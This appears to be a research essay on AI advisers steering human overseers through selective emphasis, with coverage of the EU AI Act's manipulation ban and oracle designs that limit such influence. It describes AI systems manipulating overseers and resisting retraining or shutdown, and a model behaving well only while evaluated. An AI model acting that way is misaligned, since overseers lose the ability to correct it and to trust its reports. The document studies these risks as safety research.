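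On the four analytical choices, the analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time. The figure would have been about 50% if the agent had no influence. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the agent favoured it than when it didn't.

The agent steered entirely through what it selected and emphasized. The researchers attributed its influence to "making the case for only one option". It seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. The agent was already following a rule of accuracy, so imposing one would have changed nothing.

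Some of the analysts may have gone along with the agent without being persuaded. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

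Few of the analysts seem to have noticed how much the agent had influenced them. Just over half (52%) considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and none suspected that someone had assigned the agent its preferences. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. An overseer's sincere claim to have made up her own mind would therefore be weak evidence that she had.

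An overseer who refused the agent's help to avoid its influence would probably have made more mistakes. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The analyses done with AI were also faster, with a median time of 65 minutes instead of 90.

### From small choices to the final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to make a given recommendation if the agent favoured it, but the result was too uncertain to rule out no effect. By that stage, each analyst had an estimate of the productivity gain and knew roughly what the board required, so the agent's arguments could make less difference. This fits the idea that honest steering works less well when the evidence favours one answer. The analysts may also just have thought harder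 about the recommendation than about the earlier steps.

But the agent had already helped to shape the estimate. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the four coin tosses for the earlier choices, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. An AI might therefore influence a decision most effectively by helping with the choices that produce the evidence, long before anybody asks for its opinion on the decision.

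A model's ordinary habits could have a similar effect. KIberblick reports that when the agent had no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. This isn't steering in the sense used here, because the agent may not have been aiming for any particular recommendation. But several teams using the same model might reach the same conclusion because of its habits, and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The researchers warn that this could make reviews of AI safety less independent.

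The trial had only one task, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject. Almost a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the stakes were low and the choices fairly value-neutral, and expects people to be harder to influence when a task matters more to them. An overseer deciding whether to shut down an AI would presumably care more than someone advising an imaginary cooperative, but might know less about the technical choices than these analysts did.

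### When the adviser may mislead or apply pressure

Other experiments gave advisers a hidden preference without restricting them to honest argument. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI advisers. The first tried to help them. The second had a hidden objective to promote a particular inferior option, and the third had the same objective and a set of psychological tactics.

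Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the version of the study published in the journal *PNAS*. The hidden objective was a score in the AI's instructions, which offered 100 points if the user preferred the target option, 50 for another inferior option and none for the best one. Both advisers with this objective raised the odds roughly five- to eightfold that people would prefer the inferior option. Most participants still described these advisers as helpful.

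The psychological tactics added little or nothing to the steering. In the emotional decisions, people shifted to a harmful option 42% of the time whether or not the steering adviser used the tactics, compared with 13% for the neutral adviser. In the financial decisions, the figure was about 60% with or without the tactics, though there was some evidence in the ratings that the tactics strengthened the effect. The tactics may also have made the adviser easier to detect. When people commented on the advisers in the financial decisions, 29% of those who had faced the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only a hidden objective. These groups were small, but an AI trying to steer people unnoticed might do better without such tactics.

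The steering in this experiment went beyond selection and emphasis. Some of the inferior options were products that didn't exist, so an adviser could hardly recommend them without misleading people. The adviser with tactics also invented information in about 4% of its replies on financial decisions and 2% of those on emotional ones, and sometimes tried to make people feel guilty or hurried. The experiment can't show what a rule of accuracy would have achieved, because it didn't require any adviser to be honest while pursuing the hidden objective. It suggests that banning a list of pressure tactics would achieve little by itself, but this is uncertain because the adviser without the list might have used some of the tactics anyway.

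Google DeepMind's experiments come closer to testing a rule of honesty. Akbulut and colleagues asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India about a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side.

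The results depended on the subject. On public policy, both versions of the AI changed people's opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but no better at reversing them or getting people to stake money. On supplements, the version with the honesty instruction was no better than the cards at reversing opinions and worse at strengthening them.

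Telling the AI not to deceive people had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was about public policy, but seems to have made it considerably less persuasive about health. This may be because the policies were real issues, about which the AI knew many facts, while the researchers had invented the health supplements. An AI that couldn't make anything up would have had little to say about them.

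The more restrained version relied mostly on selection and emphasis, but 8.8% of its replies in the policy conversations contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 30.3% for the version instructed to use them. The counts mainly cover pressure, so they don't show how accurate the restrained version's statements were. Akbulut and colleagues also found that a model's use of these cues didn't consistently predict its success in changing minds.

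### Lopsided and balanced questions

A rule of accuracy is likely to work better on questions where most of the facts favour one side. Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to correct an AI, and the AI's report has room for ten of the 40 relevant facts, all equally important. If 36 of the facts favour correction, an AI that opposes it has only four true points to make, and the overseer may well notice how weak its case is. If there are 20 facts on each side, the AI can fill its report with ten accurate arguments for either verdict.

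The experiments support this expectation for lopsided questions. The same standard model promoted mostly false theories much less effectively when it had to be accurate, and sometimes abandoned the attempt. But it still had more than a third of the effect it had without the rule.

The evidence on balanced questions is less direct. Anthropic's agent had a very large influence while arguing honestly, but the trial had no dishonest agent for comparison, so we don't know how much more influence lying would have brought. DeepMind's policy experiments found no difference between a version of an AI encouraged to use pressure and a version instructed to be honest, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. The studies also used different models, participants and measures of influence. A proper test would give one AI a range of questions, from lopsided to evenly balanced, and require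 it to be accurate in half of the conversations.

Many decisions about correcting an AI are probably closer to the balanced end. Retraining might remove a dangerous habit but make the system worse at useful work. A replacement might perform better in tests but have a much shorter record of safe use. To weigh these tradeoffs, an overseer has to decide which failures to count, which earlier system to use for comparison and how much weight to give a rare but serious error. These choices resemble the ones in the farming task. An AI that helped with each of them could favour its own survival every time without making a false statement, so someone who checked the final report for errors might find none.

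The paper on the Anthropic trial suggests that agents should present the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. KIberblick recommends that users write down which way they lean before they consult the agent. Such a note would at least show the overseer later where she had changed her mind. A duty to argue both sides is a stricter content rule than accuracy. An inspector can easily check whether both arguments are there, but it is harder to check whether the AI argued equally well for the option it didn't want.

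## The European Union's ban on manipulative techniques and developers' definitions

Anthropic's agent influenced professional analysts while following an instruction to be honest. Legislators and AI companies have written rules against manipulation that require more than honesty, and a hypothetical case can test whether those rules cover this kind of influence. Suppose an AI adviser sends an overseer accurate, relevant arguments for approving a system. She knows the arguments come from the AI, but it hasn't told her that it chose them because it predicted they would make her approve.

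### The ban in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans a short list of practices. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, manipulative and deceptive ones were added as a result of amendments from the European Parliament. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

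The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the EU's executive reads the article. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission finds four conditions in the text, and the ban applies only if all of them hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
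2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the object or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

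The Act's exemptions, which include research and development, national security and defence, leave some oversight uncovered. For example, Article 5 may not protect an overseer at an AI company who takes advice from an unreleased model on whether to release it.

### The technique

Subliminal techniques work without the person's awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly to notice. The overseer can read every word the AI sends her, so this description doesn't seem to fit. However, the European Commission also lists misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content to stop people noticing other content. An AI that buried one alarming result under forty reassuring ones might be doing that. The AI in the test case left the unfavourable arguments out instead of burying them.

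Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or objectively aim to do so. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to an individual. No human has to intend the manipulation, since a system can pick up such techniques in training, for instance by learning to exploit the feedback people give it. It is much less clear that good arguments undermine a person's autonomy, even if the AI selected them for their effect.

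The ban is most likely to cover the AI adviser under its third category, deceptive techniques, which the Commission describes as presenting false or misleading information. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission draws on consumer law, where the Court of Justice has held that accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. Suppose the adviser truthfully reports that a system passed 40 safety tests but leaves out the two it failed, which were the most important. The overseer will probably think the system is safer than it is, so the report seems misleading. "Misleading" describes the case less well when the evidence is balanced and she forms no false belief, as with the billionaire who looked at genuine photographs of his nephews.

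### The object or effect, and the impaired decision

An investigator who could find out how the adviser chose its arguments could fairly easily show that it was trying to influence the overseer. The European Commission accepts that the objective may belong to the system itself and may be implicit. Without such an objective, a likely effect is enough. Authorities would normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they may consider a particular individual if the manipulation is personalised. That exception matters for oversight because arguments chosen for one overseer might not persuade most other people.

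The objective must also be to distort her behaviour, which means substantially reducing her ability to make an informed decision. The Commission sets a high standard for an informed decision, under which a person should understand the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. The overseer in the test case doesn't know about those effects, which is a reason to say that her decision wasn't properly informed. But she has considered true and relevant arguments, and may know more about the system than before.

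The test in Article 5 also depends on whether she would have decided differently otherwise, which requires a baseline. If the baseline is no message, even a fair report could change her decision, since she might have refused for lack of information. Comparing the message with a fair report would isolate the effect of the selection, but someone would have to work out what a fair report looks like.

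### Significant harm

The last condition limits the ban most. The European Commission mentions physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and tells authorities to consider how severe, widespread and reversible it is. Approving a dangerous system could easily cause such harm, but many approvals obtained by steering do no harm.

In the invented figures used earlier, steering raised the chance of approval by 29 percentage points for both sound and faulty systems. If one system in ten is faulty, steering changes the verdict on about 29 systems in every 100, and about 26 of those are sound. An authority looking at a single changed verdict would have to decide whether a one-in-ten chance that the approved system is faulty makes harm "reasonably likely". If the system is sound, the changed verdict may harm nobody, but steering has still made the overseer's approval less informative. Article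 5 doesn't treat that loss of information as a harm in itself.

One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that learns to recognise when people are evaluating it, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it once the evaluation is over. The Commission calls this deception particularly dangerous because it defeats human oversight, but says only that the ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely.

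The adviser in the test case would therefore probably fall outside the ban, unless its selection created a false impression and led to the approval of a system likely to do serious harm. The Commission's general advice to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because the fines are high, supports this conclusion.

### Lawful persuasion

In its guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover. According to the Commission, manipulation is mostly covert, often exploits psychological weaknesses and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. Persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it gives people accurate, relevant information, explains the AI system's objectives and helps them evaluate what they are told.

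The adviser meets the accuracy requirement but hasn't explained its objective. It therefore doesn't fit the Commission's description of persuasion, but its conduct is illegal only if all four conditions hold. If it told the overseer that it had chosen the arguments most likely to win her approval, it would come much closer to lawful persuasion. She would still lack the opposing arguments, but she would know to ask for them.

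Consent can matter even more. The Commission says that a system using subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language is not manipulative if it is open about this and the learner freely agrees. An overseer could similarly agree to hear one-sided advocacy, perhaps because she has arranged for someone else to argue against it.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The ban has applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office handles AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others. They had been slow to prepare. In March, the Commission's list included only eight of the 27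 national contact points, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

The Commission must also review the list of banned practices every year. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) states that most of the member states that took part in the discussion saw no need for changes, largely because they had little experience of the bans in practice. The Commission decided to keep watching AI companions and interfaces with manipulative or addictive designs.

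EU legislators extended the list that summer. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that an amending regulation added two prohibitions, effective 2 December 2026. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes their wording. One covers AI systems that generate intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Neither concerns persuasion. No authority seems to have announced a case under Article 5(1)(a) by early December, so it is hard to say how broadly the word "misleading" will be interpreted.

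### The Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties under the Act, and can follow a voluntary code to help show that they meet them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this as the risk that a model enables "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, aimed either at the public on a large scale or at individuals making high-stakes decisions. This can happen through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Its particular concerns are long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

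Much of this wording suits the test case. An overseer who approves powerful AI systems is a high-stakes decision-maker, and because the definition includes "persuasion", it can cover an AI that doesn't lie. She also can't detect the selection by reading the arguments. The word "distortion" is open to dispute, but the definition doesn't require significant harm in each case. Loss of control, another of the four risks, covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that could talk its overseers out of correcting it seems to create that risk too.

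However, the Code doesn't forbid the adviser's message. It commits the company to estimate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't. In most cases outside evaluators must also test the model. Evaluators should get access, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards, which could help them find out how the model chooses its arguments. Companies are still working out what to look for. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where the Code's signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

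### What the developers' definitions cover

Google DeepMind's definition doesn't depend on harmful results. Akbulut and colleagues, who regard manipulation as harmful in itself, contrast their approach with the AI Act's focus on outcomes. Their practical reason is that evaluators can observe how a model behaves before its release but can't yet see what harm it will do. They also say that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. On this approach, it would not matter that most of the approvals in the invented example were harmless.

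But their definition still requires the AI to bypass or weaken the overseer's capacity to reason, and the adviser gave her plenty to reason about. The adviser's approach doesn't count as rational persuasion either, because its goal isn't transparent. The test case falls between the two definitions, much as it does in the Commission's guidelines. Their tests might not settle the matter, since the manipulative cues they count are mostly forms of pressure, which this adviser didn't use.

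Bengio and colleagues separate persuasion from manipulation in a similar way, so their report gives no clearer answer. They discuss manipulation under malicious use, which suggests they mean a person using AI to influence others. An AI adviser that seeks approval would fit better under loss of control, which they treat as a malfunction.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes closer to a choice rule. The February 2025 version forbids a model to steer users toward its own agenda, and it lists selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible ways of steering. This covers the test case if the AI wants approval for its own purposes, even though every argument is true. It applies less clearly if the AI's operator gave it the aim. Anthropic's constitution bans creating false impressions through selective emphasis, so it would rule out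 the adviser's conduct only if the overseer was left with a false impression.

### Persuasion in companies' risk frameworks

Companies use rules of conduct to guide what a model does, and risk frameworks to decide when it has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues extend the tests that the company reported for Gemini 3 Pro under this framework.

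OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had originally been one of four categories of severe risk tracked under the framework. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Neither approach would settle the test case. DeepMind's threshold measures what a model could do if someone misused it, so a single steered approval wouldn't show that a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's approach relies more on the model following its rules of conduct. This is reasonable if the main worry is campaigners misusing an otherwise well-behaved model, but it offers less protection against a model that is itself trying to influence its overseers.

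### The case for rules about technique and harm

These gaps exist partly because lawmakers sensibly chose to leave ordinary advocacy alone. Advertisers, charities and public health agencies choose messages for their expected effect, and many test several versions to see which works best. A ban on steering in general would prohibit most of this, and would also stop a teacher from picking the proof her class is most likely to accept. The European Commission notes that common and legitimate practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves, and that personalised recommendations can count as persuasion when they are transparent and users can control them.

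Rules about technique and harm are also easier to check. An investigator can find a hidden image in a video, compare a false statement with the facts, or document that customers lost their savings. Because a likely effect is enough under Article 5, the investigator doesn't have to prove what the company or the AI intended. A ban on choosing messages by their predicted effect would require evidence about a process inside the AI that neither the company nor the regulator could observe reliably, and the company could face a very large fine over it.

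This advantage is limited because whether a technique undermines autonomy is a matter of judgement, and the Commission expects authorities to decide case by case. Cohen (2023) agreed that the draft Act was right to target hidden influence and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but considered it poorly designed for the threat from manipulative AI. A rule built around those two features is hard to apply to the test case, which involves visible arguments addressed to a competent professional.

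Investigators can sometimes also examine the process inside the AI. If a company trained its adviser by rewarding it whenever overseers approved, the training records would show this, whatever its messages contained.

A legislator has to write one rule for every advertiser and chatbot in Europe, but a company can set a stricter one for the few AI systems that advise its overseers. It could forbid those systems from choosing what to tell an overseer based on predictions of her verdict, without restricting anyone else's advocacy. The company also controls the training and can keep the records needed to check compliance, though it may have its own reasons for wanting the system approved.

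## Oracles with restricted answers

The AI Act and the developers' documents tell companies or their models not to manipulate people. Some researchers have instead tried to design AI systems with little opportunity or motive to steer anyone. Many of these designs are oracles, systems whose only permitted action is to answer questions. An oracle can still influence people through its answers, so the designs restrict which answers it can give, how it selects them or what it gains by giving them. One way to test a design is to imagine an overseer asking, "Should this AI be retrained?"

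### Searching for a future that people will approve

Four years before the story of the valet, Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) described a similar problem on a much larger scale. An evil superintelligent AI designs possible future worlds and shows them to people, with a plan for creating each one. If people approve of a world, the plan goes ahead. The AI's constraints force it to do this honestly, so it can choose only which worlds to show. It designs a *siren world*, which looks irresistibly attractive but hides terrible suffering in details too complex for anyone to inspect.

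Armstrong then drops the AI from the argument. People judge a world by their values and their methods of investigating it, which are far simpler than the world itself. If a siren world could pass their inspection, it is among the possible worlds whether or not anyone designed it, and a search for the world that passes best might find it. The search is also likely to find "marketing worlds", which rank highly because they are extremely good at seeming good. A truly good world would seldom outrank them, since its inhabitants wouldn't spend their lives proving to observers that they were happy. Extra checks don't help much, because the search then selects for worlds that pass those too.

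A commenter asked how anyone could search through whole universes. The reply was that the same problem arises if an AI simulates its plan's consequences and people glance at the result before approving the plan, which is much closer to what an overseer might do.

Armstrong's remedies all weaken the search. People could look at only a few worlds, take the first acceptable one, or choose at random among the acceptable ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one world in a thousand is acceptable and one in a billion is a siren world, which also counts as acceptable and outranks everything else. A search of ten thousand random worlds almost certainly includes an acceptable one and has a one in 100,000 chance of including a siren. A search of a trillion includes about a thousand sirens, so picking the top-ranked world guarantees a disaster. Choosing at random among the acceptable worlds keeps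 the chance of picking a siren at one in a million, however large the search. Taking the first acceptable world works equally well if the worlds come up in random order.

Armstrong thinks people would probably have to search at least a trillion random worlds to find a good one, and that many may include a marketing world, so he suggests considering only realistic futures. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect humanity's future, such as whether to switch on each of 25 AI systems, produce 2²⁵ possible futures, or about 33 million. That is probably too few to include a marketing world. Because the decisions are important, these futures are also more likely to include an acceptable one than 33 million random worlds are. This works only if none of the 25 systems is trying to produce a world that passes inspection.

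*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the general idea with a mathematical result. It shows that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a flawed measure of success will cause a catastrophe unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. An agent with limited enough capabilities can use the same flawed measure to improve on the present situation.

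An overseer can use Armstrong's remedies only if somebody other than the AI supplies the options, because an AI that writes the list or sets the order can put its favourite first. Random choice also sacrifices quality. If retraining an AI and leaving it alone both seem acceptable, a random choice is equally likely to select either, even if one is better.

### Drawing from what human experts might write

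Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, in which an AI chooses from a probability distribution over actions that comes from a source people trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the proposal, which Taylor presented at a workshop the following year. For an adviser, the actions could be the messages that human experts would write. The AI scores these messages, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of the distribution, and draws one message at random from it.

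Suppose the experts would write a message with probability *p*. The AI sends it with probability *p*/*q* if it is in the top fraction, and never sends it if it is below. A message on the boundary gets a probability between 0 and *p*/*q*. The AI is therefore at most 1/*q* times as likely as the experts to produce any given message. If *q* is 1%, the AI has at most a one in ten thousand chance of sending a message that experts would write one time in a million.

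The same factor limits expected harm, which is at most ten times that of relying on the experts if the AI draws from the top 10%, and at most a hundred times if it draws from the top 1%. Taylor also showed that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher average score, because if no message's probability may exceed *p*/*q*, the best method gives the highest-scoring messages as much probability as the limit allows until all the probability is assigned.

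This protects well against very unusual messages, such as a sentence that happens to exploit a quirk of the overseer's mind, because experts almost never write them. It protects much less against ordinary steering. In the earlier example of a thousand true messages, the AI with good predictions gained 29 percentage points by sending the message most likely to win approval. If it picked at random from the top 1% instead, it would still gain about 24 points.

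The limit also does little when the wrong verdict is fairly common to begin with. Suppose the experts' messages would lead the overseer to leave a faulty AI alone 5% of the time. With *q* at 1%, the guarantee allows a hundredfold increase, which would exceed 100%, so it imposes no restriction. To cap the rate at 10%, *q* would have to be at least one half, and the AI could then do little more than discard the worse half of what the experts might write.

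Quantilization can also filter out useful messages. If one expert in twenty would mention a serious fault, and the AI scores messages by how likely they are to win approval, the warning may never reach the top fraction. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, identifies a general version of this problem. The method suits actions that may have large hidden costs but no large hidden benefits. If the hidden effects could be extremely good or extremely bad, only imitating the experts exactly, with *q* at 100%, still gives a guarantee. It would help an overseer to score messages on something other than her approval, such as how accurately readers can answer questions about the system afterwards.

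MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, an AI might need to send ten particular messages in a row to talk an overseer out of retraining it. If experts would write each message only 1% of the time, they would almost never write the whole series. But an AI that draws from the top 1% each time could send all ten with certainty. Drawing from the top 1% of whole series instead would prevent this, but the AI would have to plan all ten messages in advance.

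Finally, the AI needs to know what the experts would write, and in practice it would probably use a model to predict this. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied a related restraint that penalises a language model in training for straying too far from a purely predictive model. They showed that this restraint becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the restraint is based on a Bayesian prediction of a trusted person's behaviour. A predictor that is uncertain what an expert would do in an unfamiliar situation has to assign some probability to things no expert would do. If it gives a message no expert would write a one in a thousand chance, a quantilizer drawing from the top 1% may send that message one time in ten. Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

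### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove the motive for steering. They assume the worst about the oracle: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape from its confinement, and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. Somebody asks about a quantity that will be measurable later, such as a company's share price in three months.
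2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody has seen yet.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer for good. This is an "erasure". An automatic scorer waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.
4. The rest of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so persuading people to release the oracle gains it nothing. It doesn't know in advance which answers will be erased, so it has to make every answer as accurate as it would if nobody were going to read it.

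The scoring rule has to give the oracle its highest average reward for answering honestly. If the answer is *o* and the true value turns out to be *F*, one suitable reward is −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when *o* is the expected value of *F*. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and *F* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. An oracle that answers 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the penalty to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

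Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a prediction was published, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that was going to earn 6 would therefore earn 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because the company would then earn 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, which is what the company would earn if nobody saw the prediction. Its error therefore fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

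When people want a warning, they want a prediction of what will happen if nobody hears it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks hope its predictions will prove false because somebody acts on them. An overseer can use a forecast of the harm an AI will do if nobody hears the forecast to see what she might prevent.

But no later measurement can show whether an AI *should* be retrained. The overseer would have to ask something narrower, such as how many serious errors the AI will make in the next six months if its developers leave it alone. After an erasure, the developers would have to leave it alone for six months and count the errors, without having seen the forecast. To compare this with retraining, they would also need to retrain it after some erasures. Leaving the AI alone for that long might be acceptable for a customer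 service chatbot, but not if one of the errors could be a catastrophe.

The overseer also couldn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what would happen once people had read the second one's answer. So the overseer would occasionally have to decide without an oracle's forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning. That avoids hiding real answers, but the forecasts are only as good as the model.

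The design relies on the oracle caring only about its reward and being unable to tamper with the scorer. If training gave it some other goal, such as avoiding retraining, it might still choose answers for their effect on readers.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose answers from a fixed list that people have checked in advance. A list of two answers lets it send one bit of information, and a list of 32 lets it send five. People can leave out any answer that might persuade them to release the oracle, or allow only answers shorter than the shortest message they consider dangerous.

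Unlike the counterfactual oracle, it earns its reward after people have read its answer. Suppose the list names companies and the question is whose shares will perform best next week. If the company that the oracle picks comes in at rank *r* out of *n*, the reward could be

(*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1),

which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer, because several harmless answers can add up to a harmful message. Using more than one oracle can create the same problem. Suppose people think any five-bit message is safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can't check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message. They should therefore break the question into parts and verify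 each answer before asking for the next.

People can also make an oracle's answer come true by acting on it, as when investors buy a share because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

If an overseer tends to do what an oracle says, the oracle's answer to "Should this AI be retrained?" can settle the decision. Restricting the oracle to "yes" or "no", the shortest useful list of answers, doesn't prevent this. Limiting an AI's speed and length made it less persuasive in experiments, but an overseer who already trusts the oracle doesn't need to be persuaded. The oracle's answer is also hard to score, because if it says "no", nobody may ever find out what retraining would have achieved.

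Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a way round this for choosing research projects. People fund the project the oracle recommends and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. An overseer could likewise retrain one copy of an AI, leave another unchanged and compare them, as long as the unchanged copy was safe to run. The comparison can be entirely subjective if the oracle knows enough about people and how they will react. But a subjective comparison gives the oracle a reason to recommend whatever will impress the judges, which is close to the problem the design was meant to solve.

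It would be safer to ask the oracle which of 32 safety tests to run next. The answer would still contain only five bits, and the overseer would base her decision on the test result. She could also run a test picked at random, and reward the oracle for how many more faults its choice uncovered than the random test did. An oracle that recommended an easy test to protect the AI would then lose reward.

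### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, wants to train a system that doesn't develop goals, which he calls "Scientist AI". Its core is a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety argument for this system.

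Before training, software rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. If an author wrote that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the author wrote it. The Predictor has to work out separately whether the Earth is flat, by finding the best explanation for everything in the data. The aim is for the system to learn why people say things without imitating them or taking on their goals. The Predictor then learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial assumptions and a fixed body of evidence.

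The developers must not reward the Predictor, or choose one version of it over another, because of what its answers cause people to do. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Many current models, by contrast, learn partly from people's approval of their answers, which can teach them to say whatever wins approval. The Predictor could still forecast an overseer's reaction if asked, but its training would not encourage it to shape its other answers around that forecast.

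Separate code decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to compare the risk of harm from answering with the risk from staying silent, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large.

The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how far they are from the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. The system doesn't exist yet, and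 LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop it, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

The argument is less reassuring about a single decision to retrain an AI. In a close case, one probability that is slightly too low could leave a faulty AI running without any coordination. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes of this kind or people who misuse a sound Predictor.

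The overseer would again have to change her question, because Bengio and colleagues promise accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false and don't guarantee that the system would find the truth about morality. She could ask how likely the AI is to cause a particular kind of accident within a year if its developers retrain it, and how likely if they don't, and then weigh the answers herself. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the Predictor learns from past data, so she wouldn't have to hide some of its answers and wait for the results. But she would have no record of how well it had done on similar questions unless somebody kept one.

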